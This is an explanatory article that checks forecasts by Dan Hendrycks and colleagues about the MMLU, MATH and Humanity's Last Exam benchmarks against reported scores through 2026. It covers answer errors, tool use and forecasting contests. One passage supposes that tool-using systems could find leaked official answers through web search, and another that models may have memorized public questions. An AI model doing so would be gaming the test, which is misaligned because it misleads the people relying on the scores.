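# Dan Hendrycks's forecasts for MMLU, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam, checked against results

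## The three tests and how to check a forecast about them

Dan Hendrycks is an American machine learning researcher and the director of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit he founded with Oliver Zhang in 2022. He is known largely for three tests of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. While a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, he was first author of the papers that introduced MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in 2020 and MATH in 2021. Humanity's Last Exam followed in January 2025 as a joint project of his center and Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. In each paper, he and his co-authors commented on how hard the test would be or how long it would last, and several years of scores now make it possible to check those comments.

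Hendrycks also became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2023, for a salary of one dollar and no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a biography on a Singapore government website. Schmidt Sciences' *Dan Hendrycks*, a fellowship profile, lists Scale AI as well. Those roles seem to have ended in November 2026, when the moderator of a New York Times event introduced him as an adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier, according to Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026). So for some years he had formal ties to xAI, whose models are tested on all three, and to Scale AI, which helped write Humanity's Last Exam.

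### What the scores mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI models. Students collected the questions for MMLU from free online sources, including practice material for medical licensing and graduate admission exams (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). MATH uses problems from high school mathematics competitions and requires the model to produce its own answer instead of picking one from a list (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*). *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is broader and harder, with questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics.

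| Test | Year | Questions | Best score at launch | Human reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | 15,908 multiple-choice questions with four options, in 57 subjects | 48.9% (UnifiedQA) | 89.8%, estimated for experts |
| MATH | 2021 | 12,500 competition problems with free-form answers | 6.9% (GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters) | 40% to 90%, from six university students |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | 2,500 questions, 24% of them multiple choice with five or more options, the rest with short exact answers | 8.0% on all questions (o1); 13.4% on text-only questions (o3-mini) | None |

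The human scores in the last column are the least reliable figures in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the 89.8% for MMLU by using the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile wherever an exam published one (about 87% for the US medical licensing exam) and making what they call "an educated guess" for the rest. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk with no special training got 34.5%. For MATH, six students each had an hour to work through 20 problems by hand, so a single problem changed a student's score by five points. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18, missing the other two because of arithmetic errors. A range that wide reflects who took the test at least as much as how hard the test is. Humanity's Last Exam has no human score, and it is not obvious how to produce a useful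 one for a test that spans more than a hundred subjects.

The chance floor is the score that random guessing would get. It is 25% on MMLU, which has four options per question, and practically zero on MATH. On Humanity's Last Exam it is at most a little under 5%, because guessing helps only on the multiple-choice questions, which make up about a quarter of the test, and a guess on those is right no more than one time in five.

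The floor matters because a raw percentage flatters a weak model. GPT-3, the largest language model that OpenAI then offered, scored 43.9% on MMLU in a few-shot test, meaning that the prompt contained a handful of worked examples and the model had no further training. Set against the expert estimate of 89.8%, this looks like about half of expert performance. But GPT-3 would have scored 25% by guessing. A fairer measure is the share of the gap closed:

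share of the gap closed = (score − chance floor) / (human reference score − chance floor)

For GPT-3, this gives (43.9 − 25) / (89.8 − 25) = 18.9 / 64.8, or about 29%. The best model at launch, UnifiedQA, had closed about 37% of the gap. It was much smaller than GPT-3, but its developers had trained it further on other question-answering datasets.

The guesswork in the expert estimate matters little for low scores. If the true expert figure were 95%, GPT-3's share would fall to 27%, and if it were 85%, the share would rise to about 32%. The guesswork matters much more for scores near the top. A model scoring 86% has closed 94% of the gap to the published estimate, 87% of the gap to a reference of 95%, and slightly more than all of the gap to a reference of 85%. Any claim that a model has "reached expert level" on MMLU therefore depends on a number that is partly a guess.

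A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the attainable maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. The attainable maximum is the score that someone who answered every question correctly would get. It is below 100% when some of the official answers are wrong, as some are on MMLU.

The best evidence on errors in MMLU comes from *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), for which 14 experts re-checked 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, tracing them to their original source where they could. The experts checked first whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether that option matched the official answer. They found a flaw in more than 9% of the sample. The estimate for MMLU as a whole is lower, at 6.49%, because small subjects count for more in the sample than in the full test.

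The errors are concentrated in certain subjects, and virology is the extreme case. There, 57% of the sampled questions had a flaw, and in roughly a third of the sample the official answer was wrong. When Gema and colleagues dropped the flawed questions, the virology score of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 57% to 93%, and its rank among the models went from 16th to first. Virology is a small part of the test, though.

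The highest attainable score on MMLU is probably between 93.5% and 100%, and differences between models within that range mean little. The maximum would be 93.5% if a perfect answerer missed all of the 6.49% of questions counted as flawed. Such an answerer would miss every question with a wrong official answer, but would still get some of the unclear ones and about half of those with two defensible options. For example, the professional law questions often fail to state a jurisdiction, but someone who assumes US law may well choose the official answer anyway. Gema and colleagues also found that models did as well or better on the flawed questions in law and formal logic, and took this as possible evidence that the models had memorized the official answers. The auditors themselves sometimes disagreed about questions, most of all in virology and human sexuality. Humanity's Last Exam has disputed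 answers too, and its makers write of a "noise ceiling" for the same reason.

### Checking a forecast, step by step

Checking a forecast starts with its exact words in the version of the paper that carried them, because papers change between drafts, sometimes in the very sentence at issue. In the preprint of Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues described it as "designed to be the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". A year later, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) called it only "an expert-level closed-ended academic benchmark" in the version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The preprint's discussion of future models also has a sentence about scores by the end of 2025, which is missing from the matching passage in *Nature*, published in January 2026.

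The next step is to decide whether the statement is a dated or a conditional forecast. A dated forecast names an outcome and a deadline (an invented example is "a model will pass 90% on MMLU before July 2024"), so it can be judged right or wrong once the deadline passes. A conditional forecast has the form "if this trend continues, then...", so the condition needs checking before the outcome. Hendrycks and colleagues made a conditional forecast about MATH when they wrote that, "if trends continue", merely building bigger versions of the models of 2021 would not solve the test in the foreseeable future. Shortening this to "they said AI would not solve MATH" turns it into a claim they did not make. If developers later changed their methods as well as the size of their models, a high score would not refute the original forecast.

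A hedge is weaker than a prediction. Phan and colleagues wrote that "it is plausible that models could exceed 50% accuracy" by the end of 2025. Neither a score of 60% nor a score of 40% would show whether they were right, because plausible things often fail to happen. Counting such a sentence as a prediction is a common error, and it is easy to make here because the sentence gives a number and a date. The sentence does commit them to the view that 50% was not absurdly far off.

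A statement of purpose is not a forecast. Describing a test as "designed to be the final" one of its kind tells readers what its makers wanted, which they may fail to achieve. Some sentences are borderline, as when Hendrycks and colleagues called MMLU "likely to be an enduring and informative goalpost". "Likely" makes that a prediction of sorts, but it is hard to score because it has no date and no definition of "enduring". Anyone who scores it has to supply both and say so.

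A forecast in a co-written paper may not be Hendrycks's own view. The MMLU paper has seven authors and the MATH paper eight, with Hendrycks first on both and four others in common. First authors usually have the largest hand in a text, but a joint sentence may be a compromise that no single author would have written alone. Statements in the Humanity's Last Exam paper are even harder to attribute to him. Its author list fills pages, since anyone who contributed an accepted question could become a co-author. The contribution note in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* names Long Phan, Alice Gatti, Ziwen Han and Nathaniel Li as the project's leaders, and credits Hendrycks with "senior supervision", along with Summer Yue and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. It is a mistake to credit or blame Hendrycks personally for a line in that paper unless he said the same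 thing elsewhere under his own name. His interviews, and the posts and essays he wrote alone, are better evidence of what he believed.

The next step is to choose the score and test conditions that would count, preferably before looking at any results. "Solve" could mean matching the human reference, reaching 90%, or saturation, and the choice can change the date a test counts as solved by years. Conditions can matter nearly as much. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU with worked examples in the prompt and about 37.7% without them. UnifiedQA lost several points when Hendrycks and colleagues removed a single end-of-input marker from its questions. The two launch scores for Humanity's Last Exam in the table above are not directly comparable, because o3-mini could not read images and skipped the roughly 14% of questions that need them.

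Comparisons most often go wrong by mixing scores from models that could use tools, such as web search or running code, with scores from models that couldn't. Allowing tools changes what the test measures, and Humanity's Last Exam was meant to exclude questions that a quick search could answer. A forecast about models working without tools should be checked against results obtained the same way. If the forecast doesn't specify whether tools are allowed, as many don't, the test's launch scores are the best guide, since the forecasters had those figures at the time.

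Once the conditions are settled, the next step is to find the result and check its date. A developer may release a model in December that someone else first tests properly in February, so if a forecast expires on New Year's Eve, it has to be clear whether the model or the score must exist by then. Once a test is public, its questions can also leak into training data, so *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists models released after the test separately from those released before it.

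The last step is to compare the forecast with what others expected at the time, because a forecast deserves less credit for being right, and less blame for being wrong, if everyone else expected the same thing. Those other forecasts must predate the results and concern the same test under the same conditions. Often there are none, but a simple extrapolation can replace them. For 2020, the MMLU paper provides the basis for one. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that the best models had passed human level on GLUE, a language test from 2018, within a year, and had done so about as quickly on SuperGLUE, its harder successor. Someone who knew only this would have expected models to pass human level on the next test in about a year.

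## MMLU and MATH: what the papers expected and how scores rose

MMLU lasted about three times as long as GLUE and SuperGLUE had. Hendrycks and colleagues released it in September 2020, and no model beat their estimate of expert accuracy, 89.8%, until December 2023. They were right to expect it to be "enduring" by the standard of earlier language tests. But by January 2025 the best models were scoring above 90%, and Phan and colleagues gave this as a reason for building a harder test.

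### MMLU and scaling

Hendrycks and colleagues were less confident about how models would get there, and thought it "unclear whether simply scaling up existing language models will solve the test". Scaling up means giving a model more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more data and more computing power, without changing the method. According to the research they relied on, a model ten times larger needed about five times as much training data. Models with trillions of parameters would be hugely expensive, and suitable text might run short because people have written far less about specialist subjects than about everyday life.

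Hendrycks and his co-authors also ran an experiment on professional law, one of GPT-3's weak subjects. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on about 2,000 extra law questions, and it scored 32.8%, against 25% for guessing. When they had it read 1.6 million summaries of legal cases first, the score rose only to 36.1%. They concluded that more good text on a subject might not be enough. But their RoBERTa had 125 million parameters, about 1,400 times fewer than GPT-3, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a large model could learn from the same material.

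Larger models did much better over the next three years:

| Date | Model | MMLU score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI), 175 billion parameters | 43.9% | Few-shot |
| December 2021 | Gopher (DeepMind), 280 billion parameters | 60.0% | Few-shot |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla (DeepMind), 70 billion parameters | 67.5% | Few-shot |
| October 2022 | Flan-PaLM (Google) | 75.2% | Few-shot, after extra training on following instructions |
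| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 86.4% | Few-shot, with five examples |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra (Google) | 90.0% | 32 written-out solutions per question |

Most of these figures appear in two blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and co-author of both the MMLU and MATH papers. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) reproduced the test's leaderboard up to Chinchilla, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) gave the GPT-4 score.

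Gemini Ultra's 90.0% is not comparable with the scores above it, because Google had the model reason in writing 32 times per question and combined the results. With five examples and no such reasoning, the same model scored 83.7%, below GPT-4. Under the 2020 conditions, the first score above 90% came later than 2023.

Scaling was enough for most of the rise in scores, if it includes data as well as parameters. Chinchilla beat Gopher by 7.5 points with a quarter of the parameters because DeepMind had trained it on far more text for its size. Steinhardt judged that GPT-4's gains also came mainly from scaling, since it scored 86.4% without writing out its reasoning or looking anything up. OpenAI has published too little about GPT-4's training for outsiders to confirm this. So Hendrycks and colleagues were right that data could be a bottleneck, but developers found more useful text than the group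 had expected.

### MATH and the figure of 10^35 parameters

Hendrycks and colleagues were pessimistic about how far scaling would raise MATH scores. In March 2021 they calculated that, if the observed trend continued, a model would need around 10^35 parameters to score 40%, the lowest human score in their trial. GPT-3 had 1.75 × 10^11 parameters, so such a model would be more than 10^23 times larger. They called this impractical and concluded that progress would take "new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community".

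They doubted that scaling would solve MATH, but in the same paper they expected bigger models to solve a difficult test of logical reasoning soon, and a well-known programming test after growing by a few factors of ten.

Anyone can rebuild the figure from the scores they published for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that came in several sizes. The version with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%. They assumed a log-linear trend, in which every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of points:

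- Gain per tenfold increase: (6.9 − 5.4) / log₁₀(1.5 / 0.1) = 1.5 / 1.18, or about 1.28 points.
- Tenfold increases needed: (40 − 6.9) / 1.28, or about 26.
- Parameters needed: 1.5 × 10^9 × 10^26, or about 10^35.

The exponent is very sensitive to small changes in the scores. If the smallest model had scored 4.9% instead of 5.4%, the gain from size would be 2 points instead of 1.5, and the answer would fall to about 10^29. If it had scored 5.9%, the answer would rise to about 10^48. On a test set of 5,000 problems, the random error in the difference between two such scores is roughly half a point. Using a different pair of models from the same table also changes the answer. When shown only a few examples, GPT-3 scored 3.0% at 13 billion parameters and 5.2% at 175 billion, and that slope gives about 10^29.

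All of these numbers are so large that any of them supports the conclusion that scaling alone was impractical, but that conclusion assumes a straight-line trend. Hendrycks and several of the same co-authors had already seen a straight line fail on MMLU, where the three smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than guessing and the largest scored 43.9%. A line through the smaller three would have missed that jump. The MATH scores showed no sign of a similar jump, but scores of 5% to 7% are a poor basis for extrapolating to 40%.

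The calculation was also based on models that gave a final answer without writing out any working. Hendrycks and colleagues did try having models write a full step-by-step solution first, but this cut the largest GPT-2's score from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that one early mistake threw off everything the model wrote after it. But they added that written solutions could in principle raise accuracy once models "no longer confuse themselves". This was the most accurate foresight in the paper, though it is much less famous than the 10^35 figure.

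In another of the paper's experiments, extra training on a large collection of mathematics exercises let a model with 0.1 billion parameters match one 130 times its size, which suggested that the right data could replace a great deal of scaling. But a GPT-2 model that was shown the whole official solution except for the final answer still got only about 40% right, which helps explain why a score of 40% without any help looked remote.

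### From 6.9% to above 90%

The first big jump came less than 16 months later, on June 30, 2022, when Google reported that Minerva, a language model for mathematics and science, had scored 50.3% on MATH. Steinhardt explained the reasons a few weeks later. Minerva wrote out its solutions step by step. Google had further trained PaLM, a large general model, on mathematical and technical text, keeping the formulas that were often filtered out of earlier collections of web text. The largest version had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3.

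Minerva also used majority voting, which meant generating many solutions to each problem and taking the most common final answer. This works because correct solutions all reach the same answer, while wrong ones are spread across many. Voting added almost 17 points, so the score would have been about 33% with a single attempt per problem.

A smaller version of Minerva, with 62 billion parameters, scored about 43% on MATH with voting and 28% without, based on Steinhardt's figures. GPT-3, which has roughly three times as many parameters, had scored 5.2% when answering directly after a few examples. The smaller Minerva had therefore passed 40% with about 10^24 times fewer parameters than the trend implied. Since size can't explain this, the gain must have come from the mathematical text, the written steps and the voting.

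Model size mattered more once these methods were in use. The large version of Minerva had 8.7 times as many parameters as the small one and scored about 7 points higher. That is roughly 7.5 points per tenfold increase in parameters, compared with 1.28 for GPT-2. Two models are again weak evidence for a trend, but the difference is large and suggests that the slow trend of 2021 was partly due to how the models answered.

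By June 2023 the best eligible score was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. Steinhardt estimated where the gain over Minerva came from:

| Change from Minerva to GPT-4 | Estimated effect on MATH score |
|---|---|
| Better balance between model size and training data | +4 points |
| Larger model | +5 points |
| More training data overall | +2 points |
| Further training on the model's own correct step-by-step solutions | +8 points |
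| Less specialised mathematical training | −1 point |

These are informed guesses, and OpenAI has not released the details needed to check them. If they are roughly right, ordinary scaling accounted for 11 of the 18 points. OpenAI also trained a checker to pick the best solution, which added about 10 more points, but Steinhardt excluded that result because the training used data his rules did not allow.

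A version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% on MATH in August 2023. In the discussion under Steinhardt's review, someone who had helped collect the human scores for MATH argued that this result should not count, because the students had worked without calculators, as contestants do in many of the original competitions. With a computer, a contestant can sometimes try a thousand possible answers and see which one fits. The launch scores also came from models without tools, so 69.6% is the fairer figure to compare with the forecast.

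Scores without tools passed 90% in 2024. In May, Google reported 91.1% for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised in mathematics, which chose among 256 attempts per problem. In September, OpenAI reported 94.8% for o1 on a 500-problem sample of the test, with only one attempt per problem. o1 is a reasoning model, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to reason at length before answering. Its score also settled a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), which asked for the best result before 2025. The problems had been public for more than three years by then, so some may have been in the training data.

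### Was the MATH forecast right?

Taken literally, the forecast was right, because the models that did well on MATH used new methods. No one tested its condition directly, which would have meant building ever larger models that answered without writing out their steps. Developers had no reason to do that once they knew that written steps helped.

The paper was still a poor guide to how soon scores would rise. It gave no date, but a reader told that 40% would take 10^35 parameters would hardly expect 50% the following year. The conclusion was also more demanding than the abstract, and called for "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs". Minerva hardly fits that description, since it was still a Transformer, the same basic design as GPT-3, and its makers had combined better data with a different way of prompting and a simple vote. The condition "if trends continue" kept the paper's claim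 from being wrong, but the paper didn't indicate how easily the trend might break.

According to a 2023 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, which the journalist Kelsey Piper co-drafted, both papers "seemed to imply it would take a while" for models to do well. At least one author, Steinhardt, did believe this. He wrote in 2021 that he had expected slower progress on MATH than the forecasters he had hired did, and their forecasts turned out to be far too pessimistic.

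### What forecasters expected

Steinhardt had commissioned those forecasts in the summer of 2021 from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters expected the best MATH score to be 12.7% by June 30, 2022, and it was 50.3%. For MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 67.5%. They had given both results a very low probability, and Planned Obsolescence noted that they had considered even 20% on MATH extremely unlikely.

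The MATH result depended partly on timing, because Google published Minerva's score on the day the forecasts came due. Had it published a day later, the best score on the due date would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. But the forecasters also predicted a best score of only 31% for June 2024, and Minerva beat that two years early. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, a talk to researchers on mathematical reasoning, Steinhardt (2022) said that progress had been much faster than predicted.

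People did better in the second round. In July 2022, with Minerva's result known, Steinhardt recorded his own predictions for June 2023 and listed those of Hypermind and Metaculus beside them:

| Median forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | Close to Steinhardt's |
| Actual result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was too low even given what was known at the time. Steinhardt pointed out that combining Chinchilla with Minerva, which was much stronger on scientific subjects, would already have given about 74%. For MATH, he considered several approaches, including extrapolating the pace of the previous 16 months, which gave 85% by June 2023. He instead assumed that progress would slow to about 60% of that pace, as it often does after a large first gain, and got 71%, within two points of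 the result.

In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, generalists with strong track records but without Hendrycks's knowledge of the subject at first gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% in 2024. Many of them seem not to have known about Minerva yet. AI experts in the same tournament ended with a median of 80% for that year. The organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, later found in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that participants had underestimated progress on both MATH and MMLU, and that the generalists had underestimated it most.

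When the first results of Humanity's Last Exam came out, Hendrycks recalled that the best model had scored less than 10% on MATH in 2021 and that "few predicted" scores above 90% three years later, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results*. That is fair for 2021, given the contest forecast of 31%, but less so for the years that followed. The median Metaculus forecast for June 2024 was 83% by July 2022 and about 89% by August 2023.

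Hendrycks does not seem to have published a dated forecast for MATH under his own name before the scores rose, so it is unclear whether he was among the few who saw the result coming. The 10^35 calculation suggests that he was not, but it comes from a joint paper. He did not claim in his remark that he was, and he introduced it with a more general admission: "We can't predict how quickly the models will advance."

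## Humanity's Last Exam: projected and actual scores

When Humanity's Last Exam launched in January 2025, no model had scored above 10% on the full set of questions. Hendrycks told The New York Times that he expected scores to rise quickly and perhaps pass 50% by the end of the year. By then, a few systems had scored 50% or slightly more by searching the web or running code. The best score without such tools was about 41%, and no model passed 50% without them until 2026.

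### How the organizers chose the questions

In September 2024, a few days after OpenAI released an early version of o1, Hendrycks told Reuters that the model had "destroyed the most popular reasoning benchmarks". According to Wikipedia's article on the exam, he has said that the idea for a harder test came from a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought MMLU and similar tests were too easy. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI invited experts around the world to submit questions and offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

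Contributors first had to test their questions on leading models, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. These were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two other versions of o1 for questions without images. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if no more than one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

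Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts and produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. Reviewers with graduate degrees narrowed these to about 6,000, from which the organizers and a group of experts picked the final set. They kept some questions private to check later whether models had memorized the public ones. The public set started with 3,000 questions and had 2,500 by April 2025, after the organizers removed questions with errors that readers had reported and questions that were easy to answer with a web search.

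This procedure guaranteed low scores at launch. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0% on questions the organizers had chosen because these models failed them. The models scored slightly above zero on the short-answer part only because a model's answer to the same question can vary from one attempt to the next. The organizers warned that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

The scores of models that weren't used to filter the questions are better evidence of how hard the questions were. DeepSeek R1 scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, and o3-mini scored 13.4%. Claude 4 Sonnet, released several months after the test, scored 7.8% on the full set. So the questions were hard for the models of early 2025 in general, although models trained on similar data probably tend to fail on the same questions.

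### The forecast for the end of 2025

Phan and colleagues called a score above 50% "plausible" by the end of 2025 because AI was developing rapidly and scores on earlier tests had gone from near zero to near perfect in a short time. They also said the exam might be "the last academic exam we need to give to models", though far from the last benchmark.

Hendrycks's own forecast, in The New York Times, was slightly firmer. He expected scores to rise quickly and hedged only on whether they would reach 50%.

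Timing can explain why the *Nature* version omitted the 50% sentence. The journal accepted the paper in late November 2025 and published it on January 28, 2026, four weeks after the forecast had expired. The *Nature* version kept the remark about how quickly models had mastered earlier tests, but it no longer described the exam as the "final" one of its kind. Timing does not explain that change, which looks more like a retreat, especially since the paper also announced a successor, HLE-Rolling, which the organizers would keep updating with new questions.

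### Which systems reached 50% in 2025

The best scores at the end of 2025 depended on the questions and on whether the system could use tools:

| Questions | Tools | Whose figure | System | Reported in 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | No | Official leaderboard | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November | 37.5% |
| Full set | No | Developer | Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google) | November | 41.0% |
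| Full set | Yes | Developer | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 11 | 50.0% |
| Full set | Yes | Developer | Zoom Federated AI | December 29 | 53.0% |
| Text-only | Yes | Developer | Grok 4 Heavy (xAI) | July 9 | 50.7% |
| Text-only | Yes | Developer | Zoom Federated AI | December 29 | 55.2% |

Scale AI runs the official leaderboard and tests every model without tools. The scores with tools come from the *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, which the video-call company Zoom compiles from developers' own reports. Zoom has an interest in the results because its system, which combines models from several companies, had the highest score of 2025.

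In July, Grok 4 Heavy, from a company that Hendrycks was advising at the time, became the first system to pass 50%. It scored 50.7% on the 2,158 questions without images, but 44.4% on the full set. The difference is usually smaller. Zoom's system, for example, scored only about two points higher on the text-only questions than on the full set.

GPT-5.2 Pro scored 50.0% on the full set, which does not quite exceed the 50% threshold. With 2,500 questions, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so neither this score nor Grok 4 Heavy's is clearly above or below 50%. Zoom's score of 53.0%, which came two days before the deadline, is clearly above it.

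A system tested with tools can also cheat, because copies of the exam are online and a web search may turn up the official answer. Zoom marks the systems whose developers mention blocking such pages. GPT-5.2 Pro and Zoom's own system have the mark, but Grok 4 Heavy does not. Grok 4 Heavy may still not have found any answers, and the blocking may not have worked for the marked systems. For instance, blocking only the site that hosts the questions would leave blog posts and papers that discuss them.

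Tools raised scores substantially, even though the organizers had removed the questions that were easiest to look up. Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.8% with tools, about eight points higher than on the official leaderboard. GPT-5 rose from 25.3% to 35.2%.

The launch scores suggest that Hendrycks's forecast was about models without tools, in which case he was a little too optimistic. If tools count, scores passed 50% in time, but only just. Because he hedged, neither result makes the forecast wrong, and a best score of 41% shows that it was reasonable to consider 50% possible.

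Extrapolating from past MATH scores would have given a slightly better forecast. The best MATH score rose by about 2.7 points a month from the test's launch to Minerva's result. Starting from 8% in January 2025, the same pace would give about 39% at the end of the year and 50% in May 2026. The 39% figure lies between the two best scores without tools. This closeness is partly luck, since almost all of the rise on MATH came in a single day.

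Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose more steadily. The best on the official leaderboard was 25.3% in Scale AI's August 2025 update, three times o1's launch score. All the leading scores by then came from reasoning models. The organizers found that in six such models from 2025, accuracy rose with each doubling of output length up to about 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then fell. Longer reasoning did not necessarily cause the fall, because a model may write most on the questions that are hardest for it.

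### Disputed answers

Errors in the official answers limit how much further scores can rise. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific papers, noticed errors while testing an agent on the exam and asked experts to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 points, according to the findings quoted in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), a forum post.

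One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson would probably be a solid, that some chemists doubt it would behave as a noble gas, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. The question is also trivia, which most people don't expect from an exam at the frontier of knowledge.

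FutureHouse blamed the way the organizers built the test. Contributors earned money and co-authorship for questions that models got wrong, and reviewers did not have to confirm an answer if that would take more than five minutes. Filtering for questions that models got wrong also favors questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer. Almost all of those 3,500 would pass the filter and make up about 27% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. A fairly small share of careless contributors could therefore spoil a large share of the test unless the reviewers caught their mistakes.

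The organizers responded with their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, which found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers. When they counted every question to which even one expert objected, the figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. In the *Nature* paper, they argued that a single objection is often mistaken, and described cases where one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter and the others did not. Some answers came from contributors' own unpublished experiments, which outsiders can hardly check. Some multiple-choice questions asked only for the most plausible option.

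The first argument is the strongest, since reviewers who compare notes should make fewer mistakes than one working alone. The second also reveals a weakness in the test, because an answer that nobody else can check may be right, but everyone has to trust the contributor. The organizers also had a reason to want a low figure. FutureHouse had a reason to publicize a high one, because it was releasing its own checked selection of questions at the same time.

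Biology, medicine and chemistry supply fewer than a fifth of the test's questions, so the choice between 18% and 29% has a limited effect on the test as a whole. If every disputed answer were wrong, the highest attainable score would fall by about five points at FutureHouse's rate of 29% and about three at the organizers' rate of 18%.

Errors in the other subjects matter more. The organizers had students from leading American universities work through 200 sampled questions in full, removed or revised questions with problems like those the students found, and then audited a second sample of 200. They estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the official answers in the whole public set. If all of those answers were wrong, a perfect answerer would score about 85%. With samples this small, the figure could easily be five points higher or lower. But experts can disagree with a correct answer,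 so the real maximum is probably above 85%.

The maximum score could be much lower, but there is little evidence for that. If FutureHouse's 29% held for every subject, the maximum would be about 71%. FutureHouse checked only chemistry and biology, though. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and a careful reader can often prove or disprove its answers.

### Scores in 2026

Without tools, models passed 50% by the summer of 2026. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 55.5% on the text-only questions, with an older Anthropic model as a fallback, in an independent test reported in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*. In late November 2026, the highest score for the full set of questions on Scale AI's leaderboard was 54.8%.

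Scores were about ten points higher when models could use tools. Anthropic reported 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview in April and 64.5% for Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Claude Mythos 5 in June. These were still the two highest scores when Zoom last updated its list in late July. OpenAI's best score was 58.7%, from GPT-5.4 Pro. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, reached 56.0%.

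On these figures, the original exam is not saturated. The best score with tools is about 20 points below the likely maximum, and the best without them is about 30 points below. The strongest model on the official leaderboard also still leads the runner-up, which scored 46.5%, by more than eight points, and the margin of error on each score is only about two points. The next four models are within about two points of the runner-up, so the test does not reliably rank those five.

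The top score did not improve between April and July, which could be an early sign of a ceiling. If the maximum achievable score really were 71%, the top models would be close to it. But both scores come from Anthropic models released two months apart, and differences in how strictly Anthropic blocked leaked answers could hide a small gain.

The exam also measures calibration error, which reflects the gap between a model's stated confidence in its answers and its actual accuracy. As with accuracy, models have improved on this measure but still fall short of a perfect score. At launch the error was above 80% for GPT-4o and o1, which usually gave wrong answers with high confidence. By November 2026 it was 39% for the top model on the official leaderboard and 20% for the runner-up.

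Memorization of the public questions is harder to rule out, because Scale AI does not report scores on the private ones. A large gap between public and private scores would mean that progress in 2026 was smaller than it looks.

### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

The organizers have begun replacing the exam so that researchers will have another test once models reach the highest attainable score on the original. They spent a year correcting HLE-Rolling, using their own checks and advice from outside experts, and released a new version on September 17, 2026. They also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set.

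HLE-Diamond is a shorter version with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. The Center for AI Safety seems to have made it, since the questions are in the center's account on a dataset-sharing site. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* calls it "refined and updated", which suggests that, like HLE-Rolling, it is meant to have fewer errors and stay useful for longer.

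Artificial Analysis ranks models by its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from nine tests. HLE-Diamond now makes up a tenth of the index. Artificial Analysis gives each model one attempt per question and allows no tools, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. It has moved the original exam to its list of legacy tests, which also includes a 500-problem sample of MATH.

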